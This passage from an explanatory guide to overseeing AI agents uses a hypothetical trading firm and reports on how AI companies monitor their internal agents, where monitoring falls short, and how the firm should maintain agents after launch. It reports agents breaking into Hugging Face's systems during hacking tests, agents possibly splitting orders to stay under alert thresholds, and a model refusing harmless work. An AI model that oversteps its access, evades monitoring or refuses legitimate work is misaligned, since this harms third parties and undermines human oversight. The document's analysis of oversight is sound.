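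Software can also keep totals for all 3,000 trades without using any of the 100 reviews. The totals described earlier catch exposure and unusual pace within a session. For the audit, the firm adds measures that cover several weeks, such as the average difference between the price paid and the price a few seconds later. That average would reveal the $7.50 overpayments, which an auditor reading 20 small trades a day would probably dismiss. The firm can also count trades just below $50,000, where alerts begin, since a sudden rise may mean that an agent is splitting its orders.

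When auditors find an error in the random sample, they should search the log for every trade with the same likely cause, such as the same instruction or source of prices, to find out how far the problem has spread.

### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale, because they use thousands of agents to write code and run experiments on their own systems. GovAI's research summary *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how they audit this work. A separate AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. Unlike the automated reviewers that block an action before it happens, the monitor works after the agents have acted.

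GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about such monitoring. The Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathered figures from the two companies' statements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Its most-used internal platform | Most, but not all, of the settings where it deploys its leading models |
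| What reaches people | About 100,000 flags a week, of which people review about 50 | 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions escalated for review |
| Delay | Human review almost always within a week | The monitor reads a session within about 30 minutes of its end |

The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because they count different things. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. By that estimate, people review at most one in a million.

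Reviewing such a tiny share isn't necessarily a failing, because even 50 transcripts chosen at random would have a 39% chance of including a problem that affected 1% of them. But a problem that affected one transcript in a million would occur 50 to 100 times a week, and a random sample of 50 would almost never include it. To find problems that rare, Anthropic depends on its monitors to flag the right transcripts and on further automated filtering and summaries to choose the 50 that people see.

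Published tests cover only part of this chain. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Suppose monitors flag 90% of attacks, later filters pass half of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. The company could report a 90% catch rate even though its reviewers would recognise only 36% of the attacks.

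OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

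Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test of the whole chain, using seeded flaws to measure how many get past both the monitors and the people. Besides airport screening, they cite the rule that US clinical laboratories must process samples with results known only to the tester alongside those of real patients. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. (Apollo tests monitors for both companies, so it may have an interest in more testing, though GovAI reached a similar conclusion.)

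A sudden increase in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reviewing 50 a week, as at Anthropic, would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could review faster in an emergency, but doubt that it could always review fast enough.

### From an alert to a response

An audit can limit harm while agents are still working only if somebody acts on what it finds. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, almost all of the delay was in the third part. Its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

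OpenAI had already promised faster responses after a more serious incident. In July 2026, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks earlier, but the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As at Knight Capital, the warning did not lead anyone to stop the activity in time.

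In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing models. It set out several changes:

- **Coverage:** OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.
- **Notification:** it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitors surface concerning activity.
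- **Sorting:** the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
- **Default:** if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

The default is the most useful of these for other firms because it sets in advance what happens while people are still unsure. The trading firm could apply it to its audits by pausing an agent whenever an auditor finds a serious error and can't explain it within half an hour.

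These are largely goals, and OpenAI did not publish how often it meets them. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after using what it knew about the breach to improve the monitoring, so it is a poor guide to how well the system would detect something new. OpenAI also says it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring to intervene sooner.

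### Reconstructing events from 70,000 messages

Finding out what agents did can take a large investigation, even with complete access to the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

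At the trading firm's rate of 100 careful reviews a day, one person would need 700 working days to read 70,000 messages. The three investigators had a combined 18 working days. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). So they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

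Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but METR says they had to defer substantially to the agents and probably missed other errors. It still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

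The messages also had to be assembled from 1.2 million separate entries. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. At first, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. They asked for a broader set because such a search can miss whatever nobody thought to look for.

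To estimate how much was still missing, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but were missing some of those agents' activity.

The trading firm's agents make 70,000 trades in about 23 sessions, so if the firm discovered a fault a month late, it could face a search of similar size. It should check beforehand that its log is good enough for that search. Auditors can pick 100 trades at random from the broker's statements, which the agents can't edit, and trace each one to an entry in the firm's log, the instruction behind it and the person or rule that allowed it. They have to sample from the statements because a sample from the log would miss any trade that was never logged. Even if they trace all 100, up to 3% of trades could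 still be missing from the log, by the rule of three, so the harness should also compare the full statements with the full log every day.

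## Upkeep after an agent is put to work

Upkeep is the recurring work that keeps a delegated task within its limits after launch. An audit can reveal a badly worded instruction, but the errors continue until somebody corrects it. Other faults appear even when nobody at the trading firm has changed the agent, because the market becomes more volatile, a supplier withdraws a model, or the employee who set the agent up leaves. Firms can easily forget to plan for upkeep because an agent usually keeps running without it.

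### A calendar with an owner for each job

The firm's ten agents need eight kinds of upkeep. Each job has a trigger, after which the owner should do it promptly, and a regular date in case nobody notices the trigger.

| Job | Trigger | Regular date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise instructions | An error found in an audit, or a change to a tool or a client's requirements | Monthly | The manager who uses the agent |
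| Prune permissions | A task ends or a temporary exception expires | Monthly | Security administrator |
| Renew credentials | Someone with access leaves, or a key leaks | Two weeks before expiry | Security administrator |
| Retest the agent | A new model, prompt, harness setting or tool | Quarterly | Engineer in charge of the harness |
| Recalibrate the automated reviewer | A new version of the reviewer or the agent | Quarterly | Head of the review desk |
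| Update limits | A large change in volatility, or a rise in refused orders | Monthly | Risk manager |
| Train reviewers | A new reviewer, or a lower catch rate on seeded tests | Weekly practice | Head of the review desk |
| Retire agents nobody owns | An owner leaves or changes jobs | Quarterly | Chief operating officer |

Each owner is a named person with a deputy. The risk manager updates the limits because the managers who use the agents would benefit from looser ones.

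Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give an agent access to other systems. If the key to the price feed expires during a session, the agent could keep trading at the last prices it received. So the firm renews keys early, and the harness stops any agent whose prices are more than a minute old.

A limit can become unsafe when volatility rises, even if nobody changes the limit. The firm requires prior approval for trades above $100,000 because it has 4.9 minutes to reverse a trade of that size when volatility is 2% a session. If volatility rises to 3%, the same formula gives only 2.2 minutes, while a supervisor still needs 4.5 minutes to respond to an alert. To restore the 4.9 minutes, the risk manager would have to lower the threshold to about $69,000. That is slightly more than two-thirds of $100,000 because a smaller trade also costs less to buy and sell, which leaves more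 of the firm's $500 allowance to cover price movements.

Each quarter, the chief operating officer asks every owner to confirm that their agent is still needed. The harness pauses any agent whose owner doesn't reply within five sessions. If nobody objects within another month, the firm sells or reassigns the agent's holdings and cancels its credentials. The pause comes first because another team may depend on the agent without having told anyone.

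A list drawn up by the owners would leave out agents that nobody owns, but the firm can find these in its suppliers' records. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page about the withdrawal of old models, explains how customers can download their usage by model and API key, the credential that a program uses to identify itself. A key that no owner claims points to a forgotten agent, provided every agent has its own key, because the download can't distinguish agents that share one.

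### Instructions that go out of date

Most research on instructions concerns coding agents, which read standing instructions from a text file kept with the code. This context file might describe how the project is organised, how to run its tests and what the agent must not do. When developers rename or remove something the file mentions, the instruction becomes wrong. Treude and Baltes call this "context rot". In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), they report outdated references in 23.0% of the 356 code repositories they checked.

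The check looked for outdated names, so it would have missed a file that named everything correctly but misdescribed how the parts fit together. Some of the outdated names may have been harmless, since an agent that can't find a file can often search for it. The 23.0% therefore measures how often upkeep has lapsed rather than how often this caused a mistake.

Many developers revise these files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes them as actively maintained, mostly through changes to the instructions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) also found that most changes adjusted instructions, but found no clear pattern in when or how often developers made them.

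In research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, developers said they change agents' rules mainly to correct errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Each addition may be sensible, but the reasons to remove a rule are less obvious, so the list tends to grow. Later readers may also not know what a rule was for. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a study of software projects that found developers often documented changes to prompts poorly.

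Giving agents more instructions does not always help. In one experiment, context files reduced the time agents took and the amount of text they produced. In another, the files did not generally improve agents' success and made the agents more expensive to run. A firm should therefore test whether its instructions help and remove those that don't.

Jarmak recommends maintaining context files in the same way as configuration, the settings that control a program. One program in Jarmak's own systems listed a different number of rules than it applied. One file avoids this kind of mismatch by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of its source. If the source changes, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and software can flag the file for revision.

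The trading firm records the date, owner and reason for every instruction. Software flags any instruction that mentions a client, tool or limit that no longer exists. Before deleting an old prohibition, the manager runs the agent without it in the sandbox, using market data from the day of the mistake that led to the prohibition.

### Permissions that accumulate

Permissions also tend to grow, because people notice when an agent lacks one it needs but seldom notice when it has one it doesn't need. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing the agent to run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

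Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed commands that start an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that seems to allow just one program allows almost anything in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, about 1.5% of users had written only narrower rules.

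The figures don't measure harm or how often people delete rules. But one would expect this growth if adding a rule stops an annoying prompt and removing it brings no immediate benefit.

Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer could write such a rule in March, forget about it, and expose a live system in October by changing modes. The security administrator should therefore delete broad rules.

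The trading firm can keep temporary exceptions from accumulating by giving each one an end date. If managers grant two a week and none expires, 104 are in force after a year, but if each expires after four weeks, only about eight are in force at any time. A manager who still needs an exception has to ask for it again, which takes a few minutes and forces somebody to reconsider it.

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, calls this gradual expansion "governance drift". It describes firms that widen an agent's limits to reduce human interventions and never tighten them again. It gives no data on how often this happens, but cites a costly case of weak control over changes to automated trading.

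### Two Sigma's trading models

Two Sigma, a US investment manager, uses computer models to predict how securities will perform and decide what to trade. In January 2025, it agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges after a researcher changed live trading models without adequate oversight. The SEC blamed inadequate internal controls, according to the CFA Institute article.

The SEC sued the researcher in September 2025. It alleges that the researcher secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (SEC, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The models were supposed to produce unique forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy those of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the company traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. This cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two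 Sigma repaid. The researcher allegedly gained millions of dollars in incentive pay. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges.

The case didn't involve an AI agent, but somebody could change an agent's prompt or limits in the same way. Reviewing individual trades might not have exposed the changes, since each could have looked like a normal response to the model's forecast. The firm needs to check the settings that produce the trades.

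Any change to an agent's live settings requires approval from two people, neither of whom earns a bonus based on that agent's results. Each morning, the harness calculates a hash of the live settings and compares it with the hash of the approved version. If they differ, the agent doesn't start. Over the 21 months in the SEC's complaint, a daily check would have provided more than 400 chances to detect an unauthorised change.

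The firm also compares the agents' behaviour, because a hash can't reveal that someone lied about the purpose of an approved change. If two agents with supposedly different strategies start buying the same shares at the same times, the risk manager investigates.

### When a supplier retires a model

Suppose the trading agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire the model on 30 November, after which requests to it would fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it gave 61. The firm would have 41 trading sessions to move to another model and test it.

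Model retirements happen often enough to belong in the annual budget. Anthropic has retired or will retire Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after the dates in their identifiers.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It may act faster for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI is also withdrawing its Evals tools, which developers use to test models, on 30 November 2026. A firm that relied on them would have to move its tests as well as its agents, so it should keep its own copy of the test cases and past results.

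The recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5 is Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five settings that now return an error. These are relatively easy to find because the request fails. Other changes could weaken oversight without an obvious failure:

- **Missing notes:** Sonnet 5.5 returns its longer notes between tool calls in a different part of the response, which is empty by default. A reviewer's screen that displayed those notes would stop showing them, although no request had failed.
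- **Optional tools:** a developer can no longer force the model to use a particular tool. If the harness had forced the agent to record its reason before each order, the new model could skip that step unless the harness refused orders without a reason.
- **Shorter room for answers:** the same text takes up about 30% more tokens, and by default the model also spends tokens on reasoning before it answers. An old limit on the length of a response could now cut it short.
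- **More refusals:** the new model declines more kinds of request, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. An agent might decline a legitimate order, so the harness needs to treat a refusal as something to report.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results. The trading firm can do this by replaying past sessions in its sandbox. Before each decision, the harness gives both models the same prices and holdings, because otherwise one early difference would affect every later trade. If the models disagree on 2% of 3,000 trades, a reviewer has 60 cases to examine, which takes three hours.

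The whole move could follow this timetable.

| Sessions | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Correct the settings that return errors, and check the log and the reviewers' screens |
| 6–15 | Replay ten past sessions with both models, and review the trades on which they differ |
| 16–31 | Run one agent on the new model, and give reviewers 80 seeded tests based on its style of record |
| 32–41 | Move the other nine agents in small groups |

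The seeded tests matter because the new model may explain its trades more persuasively, making bad ones harder to catch. The timetable has no spare sessions, so the engineer should start as soon as a replacement is available instead of waiting for the notice. With two weeks' notice, the firm would not even finish the replays, so it should not run live trading on a preview model.

Automated reviewers need retesting for the same reason. The strengthened version of auto mode missed a few attacks that the old version had caught. A retest that included only the old version's failures would have shown only improvement.

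Published test results can also go out of date quickly. The comparison of Claude Code and Codex described earlier used the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automated reviewer, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

### People who only supervise

The people overseeing the agents need upkeep too. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to handle the rare, difficult cases for which they are least prepared.

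A trade reviewer who no longer places trades may gradually lose skill at judging prices. Reviewers can also lose situation awareness. After a morning spent approving routine orders, they may not realise how large the firm's position has become. A good summary screen could restore situation awareness in minutes, but skill takes much longer to recover.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If an AI company trains its models on users' approvals, tired users may reward confident, easy-to-approve summaries, and later models may produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk rather than something they have observed. The trading firm could create a similar problem if it set its escalation thresholds by treating past approvals as proof that trades were good.

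Mitchell and colleagues report no new data and rely on earlier research on automation and on studies of people using AI for other work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't establish that they would be worse at spotting a bad trade. A more relevant study found that experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do. These shortcuts are risky, but the study doesn't prove that the developers used to check more carefully. Some of the evidence that supervision is tedious comes from a blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

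There is stronger evidence that people often supervise automation badly than that supervising AI agents makes them worse over time. In Anthropic's trial, the catch rate was lower later in a session, which could reflect tiredness or habit rather than lost skill. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and compare their catch rates with those of similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

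Supervisors may also improve with practice. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow and authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. This is consistent with adaptation, but the frequency of interruptions doesn't measure how well they supervised.

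The paper recommends combining several remedies. The trading firm could use these four:

**Practice without the agent.** Each of the four reviewers spends an hour a week deciding on past trades from the original instructions and market data before seeing what the agent did. This takes 4 of the team's 100 usable weekly hours. It is the most direct way to maintain skill and also shows which reviewers need training.

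**Tasks kept for people.** The firm has already barred its agents from trading thinly traded shares and unfamiliar types of security, so reviewers can take turns placing those trades. This would give them practice on real cases that need judgement, but less on the routine trades that make up most of the agents' work. A different person has to review the trades they place.

**Rotation.** Reviewers alternate between approvals, audits and placing trades. This breaks up repetitive work, but someone who has just switched tasks may know less about what the agents have been doing, so the firm needs a short written handover. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study of automated systems in support of rotation, but don't say how much rotation helps.

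**Breaks.** These are cheap and may relieve fatigue, but they can't restore a skill that people no longer practise.

The firm could test the weekly practice by assigning it to only two of its four reviewers. At five seeded tests a session, it would take about 23 weeks to detect a difference between catch rates of 80% and 70%. Even then, the difference might reflect the individuals rather than the practice. An hour a week is little enough time to justify on weak evidence, but the firm would need better evidence before committing a day a week.

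Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers' behaviour, such as the time they spend on each case. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. The firm should use the data to decide when to offer a break or training, and keep it out of pay decisions.

### The cost of upkeep

There is little evidence on how many hours upkeep takes. The studies of context files count edits, not the time developers spent deciding what to change or checking that it worked. A one-line edit might take a minute or follow a day of investigation. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests for auto mode users measures output and doesn't account for time spent maintaining the agents.

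A firm therefore has to measure how much time its own upkeep takes. Each owner in the calendar can record the time they spend on a job and what triggered it. The records should cover at least a quarter, because a model change might not happen in a given two weeks, and the total should include a share of any annual work.

Suppose that the trading firm also runs three agents in its back office, which match its records with its broker's statements. All the figures in this example are invented. Staff used to spend 40 hours a week on work that the agents now do. They spend 15 hours reviewing the agents' actions, 5 correcting mistakes and 6 on upkeep:

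net benefit = 40 − 15 − 5 − 6 = 14 hours a week

Each cost depends on something different:

- **Review:** 3,000 actions × 10% reviewed × 3 minutes = 15 hours
- **Rework:** 3,000 actions × 1% wrong × 10 minutes = 5 hours
- **Upkeep:** (3 agents × 1 hour) + (1 change a week × 3 hours) = 6 hours

Review and rework grow with the number of actions. Part of upkeep grows with the number of agents, since each has its own permissions and credentials to maintain. The rest grows with how often things such as models, tools and rules change. The next table shows the effect of doubling each quantity in turn.

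| What doubles | Saved | Review | Rework | Upkeep | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Actions, for the same amount of useful work | 40 | 30 | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| Agents, sharing the same actions | 40 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Changes | 40 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Useful work and actions | 80 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 34 |

More actions help only if they produce more useful work. If a new model takes twice as many actions to match the same records, and the firm reviews the same share of those actions, the agents take up more of the firm's time than they save. The firm could save time again by reviewing fewer actions, but only if its audits show that this is safe.

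Stopping all upkeep would at first raise the net benefit from 14 hours to 20. Mistakes would probably increase as instructions and permissions went out of date. Once the error rate rose from 1% to 2.2%, the extra rework would use up the 6 hours saved, and any further rise would leave the firm worse off. Because the saving comes before the errors, a manager could wrongly conclude that stopping upkeep had made the work more efficient.

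The calculation also values every hour equally. If the agents save 40 hours of clerks' time a week at $60 an hour but need 26 hours of specialists' time at $90, the firm saves $2,400 and spends $2,340. That leaves a gain of $60 a week before it pays for the model.

Rare failures can also reduce the net benefit. A failure that happened once every two years and took 500 hours to fix would average nearly 5 hours a week, lowering the weekly net benefit from 14 hours to about 9. If the net benefit stays below zero for a full quarter, the owner should give the agents a narrower job or retire them.
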